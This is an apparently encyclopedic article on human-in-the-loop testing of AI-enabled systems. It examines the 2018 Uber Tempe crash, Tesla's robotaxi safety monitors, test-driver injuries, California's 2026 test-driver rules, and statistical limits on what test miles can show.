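# Human-in-the-loop testing of AI-enabled systems: what it can catch and where it fails

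## What human-in-the-loop testing is and what people do in it

In human-in-the-loop testing, a person supervises, operates, attacks or judges a system while it runs, or judges it afterwards from its records. For example, an engineer might ride in an automated car with her hands near the wheel, or a doctor might read a medical chatbot's answers a week after the chatbot produced them. The car and the chatbot are both AI-enabled systems, a category that the US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines broadly enough to include image analysis, navigation and language processing.

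The phrase has other uses. In simulation, it means a model that a live person takes part in, such as a flight simulator. *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation*, a page from ACM SIGSIM, a computing society's simulation group, treats this mainly as a way to train people, and adds that designers can use it to see how people perform with a proposed design. In debates about autonomous weapons, a human in the loop is someone who must act before the weapon can fire. In testing, the phrase covers work in simulators but also includes people who only read logs.

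### Basic terms

Suppose a company is building an automated taxi. The taxi is a learning-enabled system because some of its behaviour is learned from data rather than set by explicit rules. Its software learned to recognise pedestrians from labelled photographs, although a programmer may have written the rule about stopping at red lights. The taxi's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, users) in which the company intends it to work, such as city-centre streets in daylight without snow.

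A scenario is one specified test situation, including its setting, its actors and their behaviour, such as a cyclist swerving around an open car door on a wet street while a bus approaches. The scenario space is every situation the taxi could meet inside its operational design domain, including the same cyclist at dusk, two cyclists, or a cyclist who falls. Coverage is how much of that space a set of tests exercises, and it depends on whether one counts situations equally or weights them by how often they occur. Tests at ten common types of junction might cover 2% of the types in a catalogue and 60% of the junctions a taxi passes on an ordinary day.

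A test oracle is whatever decides whether behaviour in a test was right or wrong. It can be a program that flags every collision, or an examiner who judges whether the taxi passed the cyclist too closely. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The taxi company would use simulations, track tests and road records to argue that the taxi is safe enough on those streets in daylight. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft United Nations rules for automated driving, describes the safety case as the way a manufacturer organises its whole demonstration of safety. A UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 with the safety case at their centre, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

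### Why learned behaviour is harder to test

AI poses a new testing problem when it is built with machine learning. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, sets aside expert systems, conventional spelling checkers and other programs whose rules people wrote, which for a tester are "just software". In machine learning, a training process adjusts a model's parameters, sometimes billions of them, to fit examples. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and a single parameter rarely has a plain meaning that a tester could inspect.

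An oracle needs something to compare behaviour with, but there is no complete specification. Developers who lack a detailed specification fall back on checking behaviour by hand, which *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) describes as slow and poor at finding bugs. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) explains a partial solution, the pseudo-oracle, in which testers run several systems that satisfy the same specification on the same input and treat any disagreement as a sign of error. This multiplies the work each test takes, and it misses any mistake that all the systems share. *Perfect is the enemy of test oracle* (2023) covers a broader class, derived oracles, which separate correct from incorrect behaviour without knowing the exact output, but generally only for some inputs.

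That leaves a lot for people to judge. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) reports an argument that the end user is the only possible oracle. The argument has force for qualities that nobody has managed to define formally, such as a considerate lane change or a tactful answer. But it seems too strong as a general claim, because a program can recognise a collision, and the review itself gives synthetic time series as a case where the tester knows the right answer beforehand.

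Small changes in input can also alter what a learned system does. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly within a range of speeds, altitudes and weather called its performance envelope, and test teams can use physical theory to predict where it will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense points out that in most cases machine learning has no such theory, and that unacceptable behaviour can occur intermittently throughout the range of conditions. Engineers normally test at chosen points, say 20 and 40 metres of visibility, and assume that the result at 30 metres lies somewhere between. With a learned system that assumption may fail, and the method then overestimates how predictable the system is. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst cases between the planned test points.

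Sources differ on whether a learned system always gives the same output for the same input. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, outputs can change over time for the same test input. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe the trained networks that steer spacecraft as typically static and deterministic, with the same output for identical observations. Both can be right because they describe different systems. In a physical test the difference matters less than it seems, because nobody can exactly reproduce the light, dust and timing of an earlier run, and a system that is sensitive to small changes may behave differently even if its network is deterministic.

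Then the developers retrain the model. The National Academies treat each retrained model as a new version that developers must evaluate again before they redeploy it, for as long as the model is in use. A self-driving taxi that has learned to recognise scooters may have become worse at recognising wheelchairs. Developers of ordinary software check for this kind of problem with regression testing, which means running old tests again after a change. A computer can rerun a library of simulations overnight, but calling back forty test subjects after every change is much harder.

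### The roles people take

People fill at least six roles in these tests, and one person often holds several. A live supervisor watches the system work and can stop it or take over, as the safety driver does in a test car. An examiner judges performance against a standard and usually doesn't touch the controls. An adversary, or red-teamer, tries to make the system fail. A reviewer reads logs, video or transcripts after the run, when it is too late to prevent anything but there is time to rewind and ask a colleague. A scenario designer decides which situations go into the test, including rare ones missing from recorded data, and may never see the system run. The Department of Defense suggests that subject-matter experts can help test teams choose these situations, because some algorithms are so opaque that the teams can't see which factors matter.

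When users take part, the test measures the person and the system together. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a report of a conference session in Seoul, argues that the human should count as a component of the system. It gives the example of an AI that is right 95% of the time but whose errors people struggle to fix. In practice, that AI may be less reliable than one that is right 90% of the time and works better with its users. To illustrate with invented rates, if people fix one in ten of the first system's errors, they and the system together get 95.5% of cases right. If they fix seven in ten of the second system's errors, the figure is 97%. Both figures would be lower if people also overruled some correct outputs, a possibility that Helmer says testers often leave out. The report gives no measurements, so it supports testing people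 and systems together but doesn't show how often the less accurate AI does better in practice.

The Department of Defense, drawing on frameworks from its own AI office, wants test teams to assess training on representative troops rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. It also wants them to fund free play, in which participants leave the script so that unplanned behaviour can appear. Teams are to measure, among other things, whether operators know the system's limits and whether their trust in it matches its performance.

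Human-in-the-loop testing is limited by how few people can take part. Helmer and colleagues observe that AI testing typically relies on huge numbers of test runs, while a study with human users gets tens of participants at best for most systems. If thirty people run one case each, a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs has about a three in four chance of not appearing. In 2024, Helmer did not think anyone had a validated simulation of human behaviour that could replace the participants.

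### Where people come in the sequence of tests

Testing usually starts with simulation, in which everything is software. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, which comes next, real components exchange signals with a simulated world. Human-in-the-loop tests then put operators at real or mock controls, and a field trial follows. Tests generally become more realistic and more expensive with each stage, so testers run fewer of them.

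Hobbs and colleagues, most of them at The Aerospace Corporation, a US space research organisation, used a version of this process on a small satellite. Its neural network, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simulations using textbook physics, and others using a more detailed model of the vehicle. They then ran ten tests with the software on the spacecraft's processor, followed by eight that added a duplicate of the satellite's attitude control board, before testing it in flight. At each stage before the flight, the network's commands fed back into the simulated spacecraft, so a bad decision affected the next one. Traditional spacecraft testing often plays pre-recorded data into the software, which shows that the code runs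 but not what effects its decisions would have.

There were only ten processor tests, but they exposed an error in how the commands were calculated and showed that the commands came too often for the spacecraft to settle between manoeuvres. The later flight data closely matched the ground tests. However, the team made that comparison after the flight, using the real starting conditions, and it covers only one fairly low-risk task.

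Human-in-the-loop testing has its own subsection in this framework, but it does not appear in the flowchart of stages, and the satellite case study reports none. Hobbs and colleagues use the term narrowly, for tests of how operators and the system work together, covering interfaces, workload, trust and the handover of authority. They recommend starting these tests early, on prototypes, and later using the same equipment to train operators. Human-in-the-loop testing therefore runs alongside the other stages rather than third in a sequence, which also makes it easy to leave out. In the wider sense, people were involved throughout the case study, since the developers and the test team exchanged results and revised the network between rounds.

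### Oversight during a test and oversight in service

A supervisor who can switch the system off during a test has a different job from an operator who can switch it off in service. During a test, an intervention protects bystanders and is also a finding that engineers can trace to a cause. In service, the maker relies on the intervention to keep the product safe. The Department of Defense says that test teams need a way to detect and halt harmful behaviour promptly during operational trials, and that forces must be able to disengage deployed systems that misbehave. Someone then has to check whether operators can actually disengage them. Helmer and colleagues warn that many systems depend on a human to correct machine errors, and that testers generally do not check that assumption effectively.

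Software can also oversee an AI system in service. Hobbs and colleagues fitted a "watchdog", a statistical model that estimates from a network's internal activity how well the network will perform. On the flight data, the performance it predicted began to drop at about 900 seconds, some 350 seconds before the satellite missed its pointing target while avoiding the Sun. They distinguish this in-flight monitoring from ground testing. The UN rules for automated vehicles make a similar distinction. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show compliance through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, then monitor performance continuously after deployment.

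Test results do not automatically carry over between systems that operate with a human and systems that operate without one. Test miles driven by a self-driving taxi with a safety driver aboard show how the taxi and driver perform together. Once the company removes the driver, it has to work out what would have happened at each takeover if the driver had not intervened.

### Four conditions for a catch

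A human tester catches a failure only if it occurs during the test, she notices it, she judges it to be a failure rather than a harmless oddity, and she acts on it, either by taking over in time or by recording it so that someone fixes it. Suppose the taxi misjudges the width of cyclists who carry ladders. The tests may include no such cyclist. If one does come past, the supervisor may be looking at a screen and miss the error, see the taxi pass close by and think it acceptable, or note it in a log that nobody opens.

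Write O, N, J and A for occurring, noticing, judging and acting, and read the upright bar as "given". For one particular failure and one programme of tests, the probability of a catch is then

P(catch) = P(O) × P(N | O) × P(J | O, N) × P(A | O, N, J)

The multiplication is ordinary probability theory. The choice of these four steps is an ordering device of this reference, not an established model.

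If the four probabilities were, for illustration, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, their product would be about 0.05, so the testers would catch the flaw one time in twenty. Raising the supervisor's chance of noticing the failure from 0.8 to 1 would increase the product only to 0.063. Staging enough cyclists with ladders to raise the chance of occurrence from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase it to 0.25. While the chance of occurrence stays at 0.1, the product cannot exceed 0.1, even if people make no mistakes. If the failure nearly always occurred and people nearly always overlooked it, improving their attention would help more.

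Scenario designers and adversaries work on the first factor. A live supervisor tends to notice less as the hours pass (the vigilance decrement), while a reviewer can replay the recording. Judging requires expertise and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion over one's own evidence. Acting depends on the time available, the controls, and what the organisation does with its logs.

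The factors can also be correlated. A test full of staged failures may keep a supervisor alert, so she could notice a larger share of failures there than she would on a quiet road. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A tester who reports everything as a failure scores perfectly on judging, but engineers then have to separate the real failures from the false alarms.

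## The safety driver: the Uber test crash in Tempe and what followed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in automated mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data, the cabin video and the driver's phone records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes failures in the software, the company and the driver's attention.

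Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added one lidar unit (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras to the car, a Volvo SUV. The driver had finished Uber's three-week training and completed this 11.2-mile loop 73 times in automated mode. That night she was on her second lap, and the system had been driving for 19 minutes.

### The last six seconds

The car was doing 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected the woman, about 107 metres ahead. She was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

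| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Car and driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects the woman |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | |
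| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Too late to steer around her; one-second block on braking begins |
| About 1 | | | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Block ends, alert sounds, software plans a gentle slowdown |
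| 0.02 | | | Driver turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system reported no sensor faults and tracked the woman until the car hit her, but it failed to predict her path. The software based its predictions on an object's past positions and on a "goal" that depended on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. As a result, although the woman was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly predicted that she would either stay still or travel along a lane.

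The goals that Uber's software could assign to pedestrians also did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified the woman as one. A correct label would have helped, though even without one, plotting her successive positions could have shown that she was heading for the car's lane.

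After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when the object's classification changed and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers already knew, so the result shows that they fixed this fault but is little evidence about how the software would handle other faults.

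### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. They defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system went into "action suppression", holding off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over. It did not alert her when that second began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

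The driver was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency, but the car alerted her to this one 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier on the same trip, she had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have made only a modest difference. If braking builds up from zero at 5 m/s³, a car slows by about 8 mph in 1.2 seconds. At the 20 m/s³ limit Uber adopted afterwards, with the same maximum braking force, it slows by about 16 mph. Either reduction could matter to a pedestrian, but the four seconds in which the software had detected her and predicted the wrong path mattered more.

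The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere, and the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensor performance, which favours Volvo, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, also ran a physical test. It drove a standard car of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and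 left Volvo's systems on.

### How Uber supervised its drivers

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made note-taking simpler, gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, and used the freed staff to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague beside her who might spot a hazard or remind her of her duties.

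Video from a camera facing the driver shows that, for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on her first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Records from the streaming service show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it.

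Supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this driver's video before the crash. The Tempe centre had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors, and the company had no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no background in safety management.

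The programme's earlier crashes gave little warning of the one in Tempe. Uber's records for September 2016 to March 2018 list 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In one, the test car struck a bent bollard that leaned into its lane, and in another it hit a parked car while the driver was steering away from an oncoming vehicle. In the remaining two, a passer-by vandalised a stationary car.

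The drivers could have given a better warning. They told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same. Uber's software was not designed to anticipate such crossings, even though its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

### Was the lapse predictable?

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system while her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with Arizona's light regulation and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine. The case for naming the driver first is solid, because the streetlights were adequate, nothing blocked the driver's view, and an attentive driver would have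 had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

The objection is that Uber gave the driver a job that people are known to do badly. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, agreed with its findings but called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in everything except its exact time and place in an added statement. The agency's analysis supports him, since it describes people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

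Two different effects can weaken a safety driver's monitoring. The vigilance decrement, which makes people miss more the longer they watch, can develop within a single drive. Automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less because they have come to rely on it, grows with experience. Research that the investigators cite found that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so the safety driver becomes less reliable as the system improves.

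Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested directly for a vigilance decrement in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, watching the road for hazards. The share of hazards they detected fell steeply as the drive went on, and their reactions slowed. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, so monitoring was not a rest from driving. It is hard to know whether real drivers do better or worse, because simulated hazards carry no danger and experimenters have to stage them more often than they would occur on a quiet road to measure detection within 40 minutes.

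This experiment explains how a driver who is trying to watch the road can miss a pedestrian, but not why a driver would stream a television programme. Drivers in an early Google trial behaved more like that. In 2012 and 2013 the company let employees who had not worked on its freeway driving system use it after two hours of training. It told them the system was experimental and needed constant watching, and they knew cameras were recording them. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues report in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that some used their personal devices extensively and some fell asleep. By the end, every participant had shown clear inattention. Incautious behaviour appeared in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of those longer than 30.

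A longer session gives a person more time to misbehave, so some of that increase would occur even if attention stayed constant. If the chance of misbehaving is 11% in 15 minutes, it is about 37% in an hour at the same rate. The jump to 66% suggests that behaviour got worse as sessions went on, unless many of the long ones lasted well over an hour. Google concluded that it should build a system that needed no human monitor. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, still uses people to supervise its cars during tests, so it still has the problem of keeping them attentive.

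The objection seems right about the programme, though it doesn't excuse the driver. She put the phone in place before she left the garage, against a rule she knew, and most accounts of wandering attention don't cover that. But a company with hundreds of drivers has to plan for how they behave as a group. If each driver had a 1% chance of using a phone on a given shift (an illustrative figure), and 254 drivers worked one shift each, the chance that at least one would use a phone is 92%. Uber also had direct evidence of the risk, because it had already caught 18 people. For anyone designing a test, Uber's choices matter more than the driver's, since the company could have changed them in advance.

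### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it put a second person back in the car and assigned that person the note-taking. The NTSB welcomed the change as a start. The argument for it is sensible, since a colleague in the next seat makes it harder for the driver to watch television. But it is based on reasoning about this crash, not on a comparison of one-person and two-person crews. Two people who both trust the car could also become complacent together.

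Uber also installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. On the night of the crash, it would have detected many such glances, including seven of at least three seconds in the last three minutes. The chime might still have come too late during the final glance. If it had sounded three seconds into that glance, the car would have been three seconds from impact, and investigators calculated that the driver had to be braking fully about one second later to stop in time. The system would have helped more by reporting the driver's 26.5-second look away more than 20 minutes earlier, if a supervisor had acted on the report.

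Gaze is also an imperfect measure of attention. Favaro and colleagues cite research suggesting that a driver can look at a threat with her hands on the wheel and still not understand that she needs to act. A camera can detect someone watching a phone more easily than someone staring blankly at the road.

Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. The earlier rules had allowed ten hours of driving and up to four and a half hours between compulsory breaks. Shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, but the Tempe driver had been at the wheel for only about 45 minutes. Greenlee and colleagues found a steep decline in attention within 40 minutes, and Google saw far more bad behaviour in sessions of over half an hour. The two-hour limit is much stricter than the old one, but it still keeps drivers at the wheel long enough for their attention to decline.

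Waymo's approach is the most elaborate. Favaro and colleagues list twenty countermeasures under five headings: continued education, awareness and reporting, real-time assessment of vigilance, supplemental engagement, and adaptive scheduling. The tools include fatigue surveys, drowsiness ratings by observers, and an interactive mental task in the car. They separate fatigue caused by lack of sleep from fatigue caused by the task itself, because the task can tire even a well-rested person. They also observe that drowsy drivers tend to look for stimulation, which can distract them.

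However, the framework is mainly for unintended lapses, so it would only partly cover what happened in Tempe. The Waymo employees who wrote it say that years of road testing support its structure, but that comparing how well different countermeasures work remains an open scientific problem.

Leaving the factory emergency braking switched on is the measure with the most direct evidence, since Volvo's simulations and Thatcham's track test both relate to this crash. Such braking has limits, and Volvo's pedestrian system was rated only for speeds up to 43 mph. But it is a useful second safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention and so fails for different reasons than a tired person does.

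The investigators also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. NHTSA would then evaluate each assessment, including the plans for keeping drivers attentive. Submission was voluntary at the time. Sixteen developers had submitted an assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California, which has its own rules on drivers and on counting disengagements.

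### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee aboard each car as a safety monitor. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that the monitor sits in the front passenger seat. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, crediting the news site TechCrunch, reports that the monitor was behind the wheel in two crashes with no passengers aboard.

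In both of those crashes, a person was driving by remote control. Electrek (2026) describes them using reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA and kept redacted until May 2026. In July 2025, a car would not move forward and the monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek has since reported a third crash during remote driving, in Houston.

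Uber's driver failed to intervene, whereas in the Tesla crashes a remote operator's intervention led to the crash. In both Austin crashes, a monitor was in the car but did not prevent the remote operator's mistake. There were only three crashes, all at low speed, and Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can tell whether three is a lot.

The press has paid more attention to Tesla's overall crash rate. Jacobs, relying on analysis by Electrek, counted nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one per 55,000 miles. For human drivers, he gives a rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 after adjusting for unreported crashes. A later Electrek estimate, quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, was one crash per 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human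 drivers.

These comparisons are weak because the two sides count different things. Companies must report many minor crashes to NHTSA that a human driver would not have to report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that drivers generally have to report a crash only if it causes an injury or more than $1,000 in property damage, though the damage threshold varies by state. If, for illustration, two of Tesla's nine crashes met that standard, the rate would be one per 250,000 miles. That falls between the two human figures, but two crashes would be far too few to support a conclusion in either direction. Companies also don't have to report their mileage.

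After the crash descriptions became public, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them. But the monitors may have prevented other crashes, which would not be counted, so the published rate could make the system look better or worse than it is.

### Injuries to test drivers

Safety drivers can also get hurt. TechCrunch obtained records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator, on people who test cars for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The records show at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Most of the cases described involve sudden braking or swerving, which typically caused whiplash and sprains. One Waymo car braked so hard after detecting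 children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. In another, the steering wheel turned quickly, caught a driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that Transdev, a contractor that employs Waymo's testers, reported 11 of the injuries for 2025.

These figures don't include the number of hours or miles driven, so they don't give a rate and can't show whether testing robotaxis is more dangerous than other driving jobs. They also cover only employees, so they don't show how often passengers experience the same braking.

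The injuries show the tradeoff behind the choice Uber made before Tempe. A car that brakes at every suspected hazard will sometimes brake hard for nothing and can injure the person inside, while one that waits to be sure may hit someone. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 their cars were still braking too hard, at almost any speed, when the system misread something on the road.

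## How much of the road human testing covers: California's test-driving programme

Even a safety driver who never looks away can catch only the failures that happen while she is in the car. How many happen depends on how far the company drives, on which roads and in what conditions. Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to report on their testing each year. Those companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The total excludes miles driven in simulation, on private roads, in other states or by services already running under a commercial permit.

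A company needs separate permits to test with a driver, to test without one, and to deploy its vehicles commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new rules the state approved on 28 April 2026. A light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles in each of the two testing phases. Automated heavy vehicles, which California previously kept off its roads, must complete 500,000 in each. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, this means 100,000 miles before commercial service for a car and a million for a truck, with at least 200,000 of the truck's miles in California.

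Each applicant must also submit a safety case. The department asks for a description of the evidence rather than all the evidence, and it can have outside experts review it.

### Test drivers under the 2026 rules

Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the regulations, a test driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the surroundings, supervises the vehicle and its automated driving system, and can take over immediately. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the changes, treats the surroundings, the vehicle and the driving system as separate things to watch. The driver has to follow the traffic, notice how the steering and brakes respond, and judge how the software reacts to what is around the vehicle. Tesla's Austin monitors would not qualify as test drivers when they ride in the passenger seat.

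Drivers must have held a valid licence for three years, with a nearly clean record over that time, and have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company's training must include time at the wheel with an experienced driver and practice recovering from hazardous situations, and it must match the driver's experience to the maturity of the software.

The rules do less to address driver inattention. For cars, the sections on test drivers don't limit hours at the wheel or require a camera facing the driver, two measures Uber adopted after the Tempe crash. Truck test drivers must follow the ordinary limits on commercial drivers' hours. Companies must describe how they will reduce fatigue among remote drivers, who control a vehicle from elsewhere, but the sections on drivers inside the car have no such requirement. A company could address fatigue in its safety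 case.

### What clean miles can show

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). After a clean test, one can ask which failure rates would have made that result unlikely, say less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

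r ≈ 3/n

For 50,000 clean miles, the bound is one failure in about 16,700 miles. A test of that length is enough to expose a system with frequent faults, since one that failed every 5,000 miles on average would almost certainly fail during the test. But the bound is far above the crash rate of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the American rate for 2013 as about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one in 526,000 miles. A car that crashed 30 times as often as American drivers would still have about a 6% chance of finishing its 50,000 miles without a crash.

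Deaths are much rarer, so the gap is wider. To show a rate below one death per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock got 275 million because they used the actual human rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If California's test cars were as deadly as the average human-driven vehicle, they would still have about a 91% chance of driving 9 million miles without a death, so a year without one is weak evidence of how safe they are.

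The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths, injuries and crashes, all at 95% confidence.

| What testers want to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
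|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Test driving is more promising for crashes, because a large company can drive the 65 million miles needed.

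Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND's estimates, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, rely on the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is valid for very safe cars. For a car 90% safer than human drivers, the formula behind the table's bottom row gives about 70 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers. For the 20% improvement in the table, testers would expect about 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well. The objection doesn't apply to the 3/n rule, which doesn't use the bell curve.

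Another complaint is that these calculations treat the car as an unknown. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, and prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already give. Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineering evidence supports a 90% chance that the car causes one death per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it causes one per million. A million miles without a death would raise the 90% to 96%. California's 50,000 miles would raise it to 90.4%. This approach seems more realistic to me than starting from nothing, but the result depends heavily on the starting probability, which comes mostly from the company.

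### What breaks when the software changes

The 3/n rule assumes that the miles are independent, that they represent the roads the car will drive in service, and that the software stays the same. All three assumptions are questionable for test programmes.

One fault can affect a whole fleet at once. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). If a hundred cars share a flaw and encounter its trigger on the same day, their combined miles are closer to one test of that flaw than to a hundred independent tests.

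California requires companies to spread their test miles throughout the operational design domain, which makes the testing more representative, but a large total can still include few miles in some conditions. If 2% of a car's 50,000 miles are in heavy rain, that is only 1,000 miles. Driving them without a failure rules out only failure rates above one in 333 miles in heavy rain.

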